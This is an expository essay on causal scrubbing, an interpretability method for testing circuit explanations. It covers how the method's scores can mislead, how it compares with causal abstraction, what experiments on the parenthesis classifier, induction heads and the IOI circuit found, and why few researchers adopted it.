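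The XOR example has a flaw, though. The model does no better than chance, so its loss equals the loss on shuffled labels, and the formula for performance recovered gives 0/0, not 100%.

Their other example avoids this. The input is three digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the sum of all four. The model adds them correctly but then adds 2, so its absolute error is always 2. The hypothesis claims that the last element doesn't matter, which is false. When the program resamples that element, there are three possible results:

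- Half the time the replacement is the same as the original, and the error stays at 2.
- A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1. This lowers the total by 2, which cancels the model's mistake, so the error is 0.
- A quarter of the time 1 replaces −1, and the error rises to 4.

The mean is still 2. Shuffled labels give 6.0, so this false hypothesis recovers (6 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 100% of the performance.

The perfect score depends on the choice of loss function. With squared error, the mean would rise from 4 to 6 and the hypothesis would no longer score perfectly, but it would still recover about 96% because the last element makes little difference to the total.

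Cancellation is possible here because both models make mistakes. If the loss were 0 on every input, scrubbing couldn't lower it on some inputs to offset increases on others. There is little room for cancellation in Redwood's parenthesis classifier, which is almost always right, but plenty in a language model predicting the next word of ordinary text.

### Comparing inputs one at a time

The simplest remedy is to take the absolute change on each input before averaging, so that increases and decreases don't cancel out. This gives 0.3 for the pair of losses above, 0.5 for XOR and 1 for the sum. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual losses, and report that Redwood's researchers had started to do so.

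Comparing losses can still miss a change in the output. If the right answer is 10 and scrubbing changes the model's answer from 12 to 8, the absolute error is 2 both times. Comparing the two answers directly would reveal the difference. For models that output probabilities, a common measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so differences on separate inputs can't cancel. Later methods for finding circuits often use it.

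One commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* opposed switching from average loss to KL divergence. The commenter argued that KL divergence penalises an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise, even though the noise may have no bearing on whether the model will do well on new data.

A critic answered that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset may matter a lot on another. For example, a leftover circuit that memorised some training examples might be harmless on the test set but cause serious mistakes elsewhere. This seems the stronger argument, since both sides wanted to predict how the model would behave on new data. Average loss is a reasonable measure if the researcher wants to explain only the average.

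### False passes that Redwood already knew about

Chan and colleagues had described several other ways for a false hypothesis to score well, including when two features are perfectly correlated in the dataset. If every name in a dataset starts with a capital letter and no other word does, then the hypotheses "this head detects names" and "this head detects capital letters" sort the inputs into the same groups, so they allow the same swaps and get the same score. Distinguishing them requires a dataset in which some names are lowercase or some other words are capitalized.

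A hypothesis can also score higher because it omits a part of the model that works against the right answer. If it calls the IOI circuit's negative name movers unimportant, causal scrubbing replaces their output with their output on another sentence. They then suppress an unrelated name instead of the correct one, and the model does better. If this adds ten points and the hypothesis also omits a helpful head worth ten points, the two errors cancel. Comparing losses input by input may not help, because both effects can occur on the same input.

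Sampling the parts of an error term separately can make the noise look smaller than it is. When one neuron represents two features, each feature distorts the value that the rest of the network receives for the other. Chan and colleagues would rewrite the neuron's output as the two features plus an error term, and call the error unimportant. That works if the program resamples the error as a whole. But suppose the error has variance 1 and a researcher writes it as two equal halves. If the program draws each half from a different input, the variance of the total is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. With squared loss, the noise then appears to add half as much to the loss as it really does.

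In the most extreme example, the hypothesis itself gives the model right answers. Each input is a number and a game mode, which is easy or hard equally often. The task is to output the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. In easy mode, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" always earns 0. The model's best strategy is to guess in easy mode and say "I don't know" in hard mode, which earns 0.25 points on average.

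Under the false hypothesis, the model guesses in easy mode but always gives the right answer in hard mode. To scrub a hard input, the program therefore looks for any input on which the model supposedly gives the same answer. Half the time it finds an easy input on which the model happened to guess that bit, and the scrubbed model scores 10 points. Hard inputs now score 5 points on average and easy ones 0.25, so the overall average is about 2.6, ten times the real model's average. Any researcher would be suspicious of a score that far above the original, but a smaller gain could easily hide an omission elsewhere.

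### An adversary who adds detail

In all of these cases except perfect correlation, the hypothesis ignores a connection that was lowering the model's score. Chan and colleagues therefore suggested letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific, an idea they credit mostly to ARC. If a hypothesis covers everything that matters, adding detail shouldn't change the score much.

The adversary combines two hypotheses with an operation called a join, which allows only the swaps that both hypotheses allow. In the XOR example, the adversary could add that the first bit matters too, but only when the second bit is 1. The program can then no longer swap 01 and 11, and the model gets both wrong, with a loss of 1 each. The program still swaps 00 and 10, which have an average loss of 0.5. The mean loss rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which exposes the false hypothesis.

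However, joins don't expose the adversary's hypothesis in the sum example. The error there is always 2 plus the replacement element minus the original one. Causal scrubbing draws replacements with the same distribution as the original data, so the two elements have the same average and the mean error stays at 2 no matter what detail the adversary adds.

A harsher procedure, using the single worst value that the hypothesis allows, does catch the wrong hypothesis. If 1 replaces the last element of every input, the error is 2 on half the inputs and 4 on the rest, for a mean of 3. Scheurer and colleagues expected that using only the worst experiment would deal with their examples, but warned that the maximum might be a less informative measure of *how* wrong a hypothesis is.

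Joining hypotheses is also difficult when the adversary wants to rewrite the network. Two hypotheses may divide the same computation into incompatible graphs, and nobody knows how to join the hypotheses in that case. ARC had worked on essentially this problem without solving it. Chan and colleagues also lacked a way to reward specific explanations over vague ones.

They once hoped to check explanations the way a program such as Lean checks mathematical proofs, but gave up. They suspected that rejecting every false explanation is NP-hard, which would mean that no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time.

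### Claims that are nearly right

Causal scrubbing can also be too strict a test of a hypothesis. Its rule that inputs must agree exactly on a feature's value works for features like "the string starts with an opening bracket", but not for quantities that vary continuously.

Suppose a node carries a random number $x$ between 0 and 1, which the network then outputs, and a researcher claims that the node represents $x$. No two inputs will have exactly the same value of $x$, so the program can only replace each input with itself. The claim therefore gets 100% without being tested.

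The researcher could instead divide the range into $k$ equal bins and claim that the node represents the bin. The program will then swap 0.50 for 0.51 if they fall in the same bin. With squared error, the average loss is $1/(6k^2)$ after scrubbing and $1/6$ with shuffled labels, so the hypothesis recovers

$$1 - \frac{1}{k^2}$$

of the performance. That is 75% with two bins and 99% with ten. Finer bins bring the score closer to 100% but leave fewer inputs to swap. With 1,000 bins and 1,000 inputs, most inputs have at most a couple of possible replacements, and many have none but themselves.

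Small errors can also grow as they pass through a network. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, imagine a network that simulates a double pendulum, in which tiny differences soon lead to completely different motion. Their explanation of the network describes the same simulation with slightly less precise numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, but if the simulation runs for long enough, causal scrubbing will rate the explanation as completely wrong.

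Chan and colleagues split an activation into a guess plus a residual, which helps with some continuous features. Generalized causal scrubbing, a probabilistic version that Redwood Research tried, would also let a researcher say that 0.51 can usually replace 0.50, but that 0.90 can do so only rarely.

But it is no longer obvious how to define the join of two hypotheses when, for example, one gives a swap a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.5. Without a definition, the adversary can't add detail, so the fix for continuous features undermines the fix for false passes.

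### Causal abstraction and locally consistent abstractions

Causal abstraction requires a closer match between network and explanation than causal scrubbing does. In the full version of the theory, the network and explanation should agree at every matched node after matching interventions. Causal scrubbing never changes the explanation. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2025 paper by Geiger and others, notes that causal scrubbing uses the explanation only to choose which inputs to draw. The paper can therefore represent any causal scrubbing experiment with three variables: the input, the output, and whether scrubbing took place.

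In practice, Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions test a weaker condition than the full theory requires. Researchers intervene on both the network and the explanation, but compare only the final outputs. To compare the intermediate nodes, they would need a translation $\tau$ from the network's activations to the explanation's values, which they rarely have.

Locally consistent abstractions, which Jenner had proposed earlier, do use such a translation. They check the explanation one step at a time. If $a$ stands for the activations that feed into a node $v$, then

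$$\tau_v\big(G_v(a)\big) = I_v\big(\tau(a)\big),$$

where $G_v$ is the network's computation at that node and $I_v$ is the explanation's. In other words, computing a step in the network and translating the result should give the same answer as translating first and computing the step in the explanation. Errors have no chance to build up, so the double pendulum gets a good score.

Jenner and colleagues compared how the methods treat several awkward explanations:

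| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Locally consistent abstractions | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every node just stores whatever it receives | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Includes an invented mechanism that never affects the output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Mentions only one of two identical mechanisms whose results the network averages | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts | Rejects |

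Any explanation that passes full causal abstraction also passes interchange interventions and local consistency. Jenner and colleagues thought that for any other pair of methods, each probably accepts some explanations that the other rejects. They still expected the methods to agree on most explanations in practice.

### Strict or permissive?

Causal scrubbing can be stricter than the check for locally consistent abstractions. The explanation that mentions only one of two identical mechanisms passes the local check but fails causal scrubbing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, therefore oversimplifies when it ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest approach, locally consistent abstractions second and causal scrubbing last.

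But the review is right that many flawed hypotheses can pass causal scrubbing, since a researcher can avoid failure by claiming very little and the score is usually an average, which can hide errors.

Causal scrubbing has a reputation for being strict with specific claims because it makes all the swaps at once, inside the circuit as well as outside it, and measures their combined effect with one score. Suppose a circuit has ten parts, and replacing any one of them according to the hypothesis preserves 95% of the performance. Each part looks fine when tested separately, but if the losses multiply, replacing all ten preserves only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

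Changing several parts of a network at once also catches mistakes that single changes can't. Jenner and colleagues describe a network that runs several copies of one computation and takes a majority vote. Swapping one copy at a time would never reveal false claims about individual copies, because the other copies outvote the changed one. Causal scrubbing rejects an explanation that makes such claims, and so do newer forms of interchange intervention that change several nodes together.

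The difficulty of each of these tests depends on which interventions the researcher runs. In Asiaee's example, swapping each variable in an explanation with probability 0.5 is a much harsher test than swapping each with probability 0.1. Causal scrubbing doesn't leave this choice to the researcher, which makes it harder to get a good score through gentle interventions, though a vague hypothesis can make the test easier in much the same way.

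Causal abstraction also has loopholes. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough translation between network and explanation can match any network to any algorithm. The translation then performs the computation that the network should be performing, much as a lookup table does when causal scrubbing allows arbitrary rewrites.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of such tests so far in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They took ten simulated systems with known explanations, deliberately broke either the system or the explanation, and checked whether more than thirty metrics could distinguish the valid explanations from the broken ones. Only metrics based on interventions did so reliably, and only when they also intervened on the parts the explanation leaves out.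 In many versions of causal abstraction, researchers assume without testing that those parts don't matter, but causal scrubbing resamples them in every run.

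## Experiments on trained networks: which explanations held up

Redwood tried causal scrubbing on two small transformers, one that classifies strings of parentheses and one that predicts ordinary text. A member of the team later tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. For the two small transformers, the researchers kept revising their hypotheses and scoring them again, so we can see which changes helped as well as how high the scores got.

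### The parenthesis classifier

The classifier has three layers with two attention heads each. Its input is a start token followed by up to 40 parentheses, and it outputs its classification at the start token's position. Unlike in GPT-2, every position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones.

Redwood had already studied this network with other methods and had a fairly detailed explanation of how it works. Chan and colleagues turned that explanation into formal hypotheses and tested each on 2,000 scrubbed inputs. They drew these from 100,000 randomly generated strings, about 26% of them balanced, and left out the harder strings in the training data because the network performs poorly on them.

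According to the story, the network works from right to left. At each position it computes what share of the parentheses from there to the end of the string are opening ones. It then applies two tests:

- The count test asks whether exactly half of the whole string consists of opening parentheses, and whether the first one is an opening one.
- The horizon test asks whether the share stays at or below half at every position. If it rises above half, some opening parenthesis has no partner to its right.

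A string is balanced if it passes both the count test and the horizon test. The string `)(()` fails the count test because it starts with a closing parenthesis. The string `())(` passes the count test but fails the horizon test because nothing closes its last parenthesis. The check on the first parenthesis is redundant, since any string that starts with a closing one also fails another check, but the network still seems to make it.

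Chan and colleagues split the explanation into three claims. They number layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer.

1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 pass the result of the count test to the output, and head 2.1 passes the result of the horizon test. Nothing else that feeds directly into the output matters.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their result from the position of the first parenthesis. Head 0.0 has recorded the share of opening parentheses there, and the embedding shows whether the first one is open.
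3. Head 2.1 reads every position, and all that matters at each one is whether the horizon test passes there.

The fourth column below shows Redwood's published scores. The last column rescales the same losses against a different zero point, the loss of a constant guess.

| Claims tested | Loss | Accuracy | Recovered (zero = shuffled labels) | Recovered (zero = constant guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
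| 1 | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |

### What moved the parenthesis scores

The first version of claim 1 left out the check on the first parenthesis and scored 88%. When the reference string was balanced, the program could draw `)(()` for head 1.0 or 2.0, because that string has as many opening parentheses as closing ones. Both heads treat it as unbalanced, so they pushed the network towards the wrong answer. Adding the check ruled out these draws and cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65.

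Chan and colleagues point out that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing, even though the result looks like a success for the method. The two versions of the test agree on most strings, so the wrong one does nearly as well as the right one. The researchers noticed the problem because they had already plotted what head 2.0 does on different kinds of string.

Claim 2 scored 88%, but a control experiment weakened the case for it. Chan and colleagues took head 0.0's contribution to the two count heads from a random string, and the score was still 84%, so the most interesting part of the claim accounts for only four percentage points.

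The researchers also tested a formula for the output of head 0.0. Opening parentheses push the output one way along a line and closing parentheses push it the other way, so the share of opening parentheses determines where on the line the output lies. The program kept the formula's prediction and resampled the part of the output that the formula didn't predict, and the score stayed at 88%. However, if scrambling the head's entire output lowers the score by only four points, a bad formula couldn't have lowered it much more.

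Claim 3 is much harder to satisfy. Head 2.1 looks for a failure anywhere in the string, and the program draws a separate input for each of up to 40 positions. Suppose each draw has a 2% chance of containing some sign of imbalance that the hypothesis overlooks. The chance that at least one of the 40 does is

$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 55\%,$$

and one can be enough to make the network answer "unbalanced". In the first version of this experiment, which scored 77%, the loss on balanced strings was 3.61.

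Chan and colleagues traced part of the problem to head 0.0. They had assumed that it attends only to its own position and those to its right, but it also attends somewhat to earlier positions, which shifts the share it computes. Using the adjusted share raised the score to 84%. They proved that the adjusted horizon test, combined with the count test, still classifies every string correctly, so the revision changed their account of the intermediate steps but the overall algorithm remained correct.

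In a further experiment, Chan and colleagues returned to the version of the hypothesis that scored 77%. At each position, head 2.1 reads a sum of terms from earlier parts of the network. When the team specified these terms separately, the program drew them from different strings, and the score rose to 84%. A more specific hypothesis should normally score lower, but here mixing terms from several strings diluted the stray signs of imbalance. The team discounted the gain because the hypothesis also allows the program to draw all the terms from one string, which brings the score back to 77%.

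### Why the more specific claims scored lower

Claim 1 is only about what information three heads pass to the output. The program can draw a new string for each head, but it then runs the network normally on that string to get the head's value. Claims 2 and 3 are about how the heads arrive at their results, so the program also mixes strings inside the computation that leads to each head. Any small mismatch between the claimed feature and the real one can then reduce the network's performance.

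Claims 1 and 2 together have a loss of 0.53, claims 1 and 3 have a loss of 0.68, and all three have a loss of 1.22, almost exactly the sum of the first two losses. By the end, the team had made more claims and the test had detected more of the inaccuracies, so the drop from 93% to 72% doesn't mean that they understood the network less well than at the start.

Some of the loss comes from a route that the hypothesis omits. Head 1.1 seems to detect some failures of the horizon test and pass that information to head 2.0, which was supposed to handle only the count test. This fits the earlier observation that head 2.0 already pushes towards "unbalanced" on about half the strings that fail only the horizon test. Under claim 2 this route is unimportant, so the program scrambles it.

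The bigger problem is the zero point, which inflates scores when a network is as confident as this one. Always giving "balanced" a probability of 26% would score 87%, with a loss of 0.57, less than half that of the full explanation. A team member pointed this out in a comment after publication and apologised for omitting the comparison.

The defence was that scrubbing leaves the network very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss, and that adjusting its confidence would probably bring the loss well below the constant guesser's. The accuracy figures support this. The network scrubbed under all three claims is right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The explanation captures something real about the classifier, but the 72% figure greatly overstates how good it is.

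### Induction in a two-layer model

Redwood's second experiment used an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes how the team looked at where the heads attend and found two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first.

The team scored the hypotheses only on passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, that ended in a token after which induction tends to be useful. To choose these tokens, they compared two simple predictors. One used only how often each token follows another in general, and the other also boosted whatever had followed the token earlier in the same passage. They chose a token if the second predictor did better after it on average. Because they selected passages only by the last token, many of the passages were cases where induction gave the wrong answer. Scores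 were lower on unfiltered text.

The zero point also differs from the one in the parenthesis experiment. The model's loss on the chosen passages was 0.160. When the two induction heads received an unrelated passage, the loss rose to 0.213, which counted as 0%. A score therefore measures how much of the induction heads' 0.053 contribution is preserved, without being inflated by the rest of the model's performance. If the zero point had been a loss of 1.0, even the hypothesis that scored 35% would have scored about 96%.

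This first hypothesis was the standard account of induction, with one claim for each of the three routes into an induction head:

- The query depends only on the current token's embedding.
- The key depends only on the previous-token head, which always reads the token just before.
- The value depends only on the embedding of the token to be copied.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
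|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds average effect of first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first three number columns give the score when the program scrubs one route and leaves the other two alone. In every row, the product of these three scores is within two points of the combined score. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 36%. So the combined score is low because an induction head needs all three routes to work, and a moderate error in each leaves little of the behaviour. The low score doesn't come from an unusual interaction between the routes.

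### From 35% to 86%

The first revision took into account a predictable change that the first layer makes to a token's vector in the residual stream. The change occurs because many first-layer heads attend heavily to the current token. The induction heads can learn to adjust to it, but the standard explanation treated it as irrelevant. The new hypothesis let information about the current token, or the previous token in the case of the key, pass through all the first-layer heads. It still took those heads' attention patterns from an unrelated passage, so an induction head could use their typical behavior but not their response to the particular text. This revision brought the score to 62%.

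The second revision let the query and key depend on the last three tokens instead of one. The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears for the second time, the "D" before it also matches, so an induction head that uses both tokens has stronger evidence for predicting "ley" than one that uses only "urs". The score rose to 76%, and the team found that no smaller set of positions worked nearly as well.

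Averaging caused the next problem. Three of the first-layer heads often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for instance, one of them attends to every earlier "Democratic". The positions of these copies differ between passages, so an attention pattern borrowed from another passage points at the wrong words. When the team ran these three heads and the previous-token head without scrubbing, the score rose to 91%.

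Redwood Research wasn't satisfied with 91%, because the hypothesis had reached that score by no longer specifying what the four heads did. The team looked for a more specific version. Heads in the first layer take only token embeddings as input, so attending to five copies of "Democratic" gives the same result as attending to one. The three heads should therefore behave almost as if they always attended to the current token. The team rewrote each of these heads' outputs as that simplified version plus an error term, and took the error term from the unrelated passage. The query score fell only from 98% to 97%. The team also returned the previous-token head to its scrubbed form, which lowered the key score. The total came to 86%, the figure Redwood Research gave in the main post.

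A last refinement, which the main post leaves out, accounted for positions where the previous-token head behaves unusually. In "I've", the model splits the apostrophe into two tokens, and at "ve" the head attends past both of them to "I". The head also behaves unusually after "a" or "an", and at full stops and the word "to". The team sorted positions into typical and atypical ones and swapped attention patterns only within each group. This rule is crude because it groups behaviours that have little in common, but it raised the score to 89%.

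The hypotheses were about which routes information takes and which positions it comes from, so figures of 86% or 89% do not mean that anyone understood that share of what the induction heads compute. Every node in the interpretation stored whatever it received, so the experiment never tested whether, for example, the query represents the identity of a word or something more complicated. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* acknowledges that the final hypotheses are neither fully specific nor fully understandable to a human. Goldowsky-Dill and others later studied induction again using path patching.

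The 35% wasn't much of a surprise either. The team described the first experiment to some of the researchers who wrote Anthropic's induction heads paper and asked them to predict the result, which they did roughly correctly. They evidently considered the standard account a simplification. Shlegeris went further in a later review of the work, concluding that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed. The experiments support his conclusion for this model, although every later version of the account keeps the routes named in the standard one.

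### The IOI circuit

Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, applied causal scrubbing to the paper's circuit while working at Redwood. He used a simplified setup with two inputs per run. Routes inside the circuit received the original sentence, and all other routes received a sentence with the same template but different names. He then measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names as a percentage of the original difference, so 0% means the model favored neither name.

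His first experiment allowed every route through the MLPs, since the paper hadn't studied them. Among the attention heads, it included only those in the circuit, connected through queries, keys and values at the positions the paper had specified. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference. His second experiment allowed only direct connections between the heads in the circuit, and the scrubbed model kept 22%.

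In the paper, mean-ablating everything outside the circuit had kept 87%. Variengien gives two reasons for the gap. First, resampling did more harm than averaging here, because a head that receives another sentence supplies a wrong name instead of an average. Second, his test examined the connections between heads, while the paper's examined the heads themselves. Mean-ablating the heads outside the circuit still lets any head inside it use the output of any other, whereas scrubbing removes the connections that the explanation doesn't mention.

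The circuit did poorly even though his test was lenient in one respect. The replacement sentences still had one name that occurred twice, so the routes outside the circuit could still carry information that a name had been repeated, and possibly where. Wang and colleagues had used sentences with three different names to prevent this.

The results also varied widely from sentence to sentence. The standard deviation was 57% of the original difference in the first experiment and 64% in the second. With 100 sentences, the standard error of each average is about six points, so both averages are clearly well below 87%. If the differences follow a bell curve, the scrubbed model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on about a fifth of the sentences in the first experiment and over a third in the second. The intact model almost never does this. Variengien couldn't explain the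 variation and suspected that GPT-2 processes different names through different internal mechanisms.

Shlegeris called these results "mediocre". Variengien thought the circuit was probably still one of the best small sets of routes for describing the behaviour, but that many other routes matter and nobody has a short way to describe them. The results made him less confident in the explanation, though not enough to strongly question the paper's claims. His judgment seems fair for the claim that these heads are important. The circuit is harder to defend as an account of *how* GPT-2 small does the task, because keeping only the connections in that account loses at least half the effect.

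### Toy models that did well

The clearest successes came from networks trained to do one small mathematical task. One such task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had explained how a small transformer does this. It represents numbers as waves with a few key frequencies, much as the angle of a clock hand represents an hour, and combines the waves to add the numbers. As Chan and colleagues describe, Nanda and Lieberum had supported this explanation by showing that removing the key frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing random others had no effect.

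In the comments on Redwood Research's post, one researcher said this explanation held up quite well when checked with a hand-written version of causal scrubbing. The same researcher had also checked explanations of networks that learn other group operations (modular addition is one such operation), but didn't say how well those held up. Neither check has a score, so we can't compare the result with 72% or 86%.

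The other successes came from two challenges set by Stephen Casper. He had trained small networks on labels that followed a hidden rule, and he asked others to work out the rule and how the network computed it. Marius Hobbhahn and Stefan Heimersheim solved both challenges and used tests in the style of causal scrubbing to confirm their solutions. These are good cases for the method because Casper knew the rule and could tell them whether they had found it. He couldn't confirm the mechanism in the same way, because training had produced it.

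The parenthesis classifier is also a toy model with one job, and it gets nearly every random string right, yet its full explanation scored worse than a constant guess. Small size alone is therefore not enough for an explanation to hold up. One likely difference is that this network follows a clean algorithm less closely. It computes its shares with uneven attention, makes a redundant check, and sends some of the same information along two routes, so a short explanation of a network like this will always leave something out.

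### Did the test reject most hypotheses?

Causal scrubbing sets no threshold for passing, so strictly speaking it never rejected an explanation. Still, people often summarise the experiments by saying that it rejected most of the explanations it tested, and there is a good deal of truth in that. Shlegeris encouraged this reading when he wrote that the work's core contribution was negative results about interpretability.

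Shlegeris wrote that a result like 95% would have inclined him to call an explanation basically correct, though he was explaining that he no longer knew how to interpret the scores. None of the published scores for the three main behaviours reaches 95%. The closest is 93%, for claim 1 about the parenthesis classifier, which explains little about how the network works. If the pass mark were 80%, the last three induction hypotheses would pass, as would every version of the parenthesis explanation except the full one and the first attempt at claim 3. But a score of 80% on the parenthesis scale is worse than a constant guess, so the same pass mark can't be used for both behaviours.

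The number of cases is also very small. Redwood reported detailed scores for two networks and Variengien for a third, and members of one organisation did all of this work. "Most hypotheses" therefore refers to a handful of explanations and their revisions, alongside a few toy models that did well. The researchers chose these behaviours partly because they looked easy to explain. That makes the low scores more worrying, because explanations of harder behaviours would probably score even lower.

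A hypothesis can also be rejected for being incomplete rather than wrong, because it treats whatever it leaves out as unimportant. Researchers need to tell these failures apart to decide what to do next, and the revisions give some idea of how. If adding a route improves the score, as it did repeatedly for induction, the original explanation was mostly incomplete. If redefining a feature improves the score, as when Chan and colleagues added the check on the first parenthesis, part of the explanation was wrong. Variengien guessed that the IOI circuit is incomplete, but he didn't go on to find the missing routes, so nobody has confirmed it.

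The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that short, human-readable explanations of the behaviours in these three networks left out a lot that mattered. Redwood could recover most of the induction heads' effect by adding detail, but the explanation became longer and harder to understand.

A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that the experiments on induction and the parenthesis classifier give "numbers like 20% and 50%". But the published scores are 35% to 91% for the complete induction hypotheses and 72% to 93% for the parenthesis classifier. The earlier draft has the same parenthesis scores, so Redwood didn't revise those upwards before publication.

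He may have been thinking of Variengien's IOI results, which were 22% and 50%, although he named the other two experiments. Or he may have had a different baseline in mind. Claim 1 about the parenthesis classifier recovers 48% when measured against a constant guess, and testing the induction hypotheses on unfiltered text would have lowered their scores by an unpublished amount. He didn't say which results or baselines his two numbers came from.

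## Why few researchers ran the test: testimony and the record of use

Shlegeris explained why he thought causal scrubbing hadn't caught on in a review that he posted under Redwood's original announcement on 2 January 2024. He still considered the method a solid intellectual contribution, and its score by far the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour someone has explained. But few people had built on the work, and he suspected these were the main reasons:

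- Causal scrubbing is "moderately annoying to implement".
- It makes explanations look bad, so researchers have little incentive to get it working. Shlegeris thought the explanations looked bad because they really were unimpressive.
- Interpretability researchers don't focus much on whether their explanations are faithful, and Redwood hadn't convinced many of them that a low score means an explanation is missing something important.

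Shlegeris himself had lost interest in the method. He believed that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that nobody was going to. If he is right, there isn't much point in measuring faithfulness precisely.

The researcher who had checked the modular addition explanation replied that there had been more follow-up than this suggested, citing that check, the solutions to Casper's two challenges, and Jenner's then-ongoing research on related methods. But the researcher agreed that consistently low scores were part of the reason for the lack of adoption. None of the examples explained a language model trained on ordinary text, so they don't conflict with Shlegeris's view of non-toy models.

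### Cited often, run rarely

Almost three years later, a long review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), described causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit. Papers do often cite it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* each give it one sentence, the first crediting it with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation and the second listing it among related work. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the whole procedure as a method that biostatistics researchers could use.

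A citation count would therefore be a poor measure of how many people have run the test. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025), a study of how the model recognises sentiment, states that causal scrubbing and other new tools "have rarely been applied to foundational questions", but its own experiments use activation patching.

A few papers did run it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network trained to find cheese in a maze. The researchers hypothesized that 11 channels at one point in the network track where the cheese is. If so, their activations should be interchangeable between any two mazes with the cheese in the same place. They swapped the activations this way, and the network's behaviour hardly changed. They compared this with swaps from mazes with the cheese somewhere else, and with swaps in 11 other channels chosen at random.

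This is a proper but easy use of the method. The hypothesis has only one important node between the input and the output, so it doesn't explain how the network locates the cheese or what it does with the information. Replacements are also easy to find, because a maze has a limited number of places to put the cheese.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) tested a more ambitious claim, that a small transformer trained to find paths through trees works backwards from the goal. If the goal is G and the tree has a branch from E to G, the network would step back to E, then look for the branch leading to E, and so on. The attention heads in each layer after the first can take one such step, so a network with $L$ layers should manage up to $L-1$ of them. The researchers resampled the heads according to this hypothesis and recovered close to 100% of the performance on paths up to that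 length. This is probably the best result anyone outside Redwood has published with the method, because the hypothesis describes an algorithm and also predicts the path length beyond which it should fail.

Other papers used only part of the test. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) used the name "causal scrubbing" for a looser test. Its models decode speech from brain activity while a person speaks aloud, mouths the words or imagines them. The researchers took the activations of 16 channels, or of a quarter of the time steps, from an example in another mode and filled in the rest from a random example. This tests where the model holds information shared between modes, but not how any part of the model uses it.

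OpenAI researchers came closer to the original test on language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers in which most weights are zero, hoping to get simpler circuits. They split causal scrubbing into two conditions and found that even one alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They validated their circuits with mean ablation instead.

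There may well be other cases, since the brain-to-speech study shows that the name doesn't reliably indicate what people ran. But in the cases found so far, the method gave near-perfect scores on small networks trained for one task, and the one large AI company known to have tried it on language models switched to an easier test.

### What it took to run

Redwood Research ran its experiments with its own library for rewriting and manipulating computational graphs. When announcing its research programme REMIX, Redwood wrote that the library allowed experiments that would be "quite error-prone and painful with other tools". In late 2022, anyone outside Redwood who wanted to run causal scrubbing had to use those other tools. The researcher who checked the modular addition explanation used a hand-written implementation, and even Variengien, who worked at Redwood, used a simplified version.

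Running time was another obstacle. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the circuit-searching program ACDC, calls causal scrubbing impractical for "somewhat complicated causal hypotheses" because treeification makes the number of paths grow exponentially. Suppose an interpretation has ten layers of three nodes, and every node feeds into all three nodes in the next layer. Those 30 nodes produce $3^{10}$, or 59,049, paths. With 2,000 scrubbed inputs, the number Redwood used for the parenthesis classifier, a causal scrubbing program would have to follow about 118 million paths.

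However, hardly anyone had an explanation that complicated. Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about the parenthesis classifier needed at most 51 inputs per run, and the cheese hypothesis needs two or three. Exponential running time would be a good reason not to scrub a detailed explanation of a large model, but it can't explain why researchers didn't scrub the short explanations they were publishing.

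The dataset could be a bigger problem for explanations of how a model handles ordinary text, because causal scrubbing can't test a claim without matching inputs. Researchers can easily generate mazes or trees as needed, but with ordinary text they depend on whatever matching passages exist.

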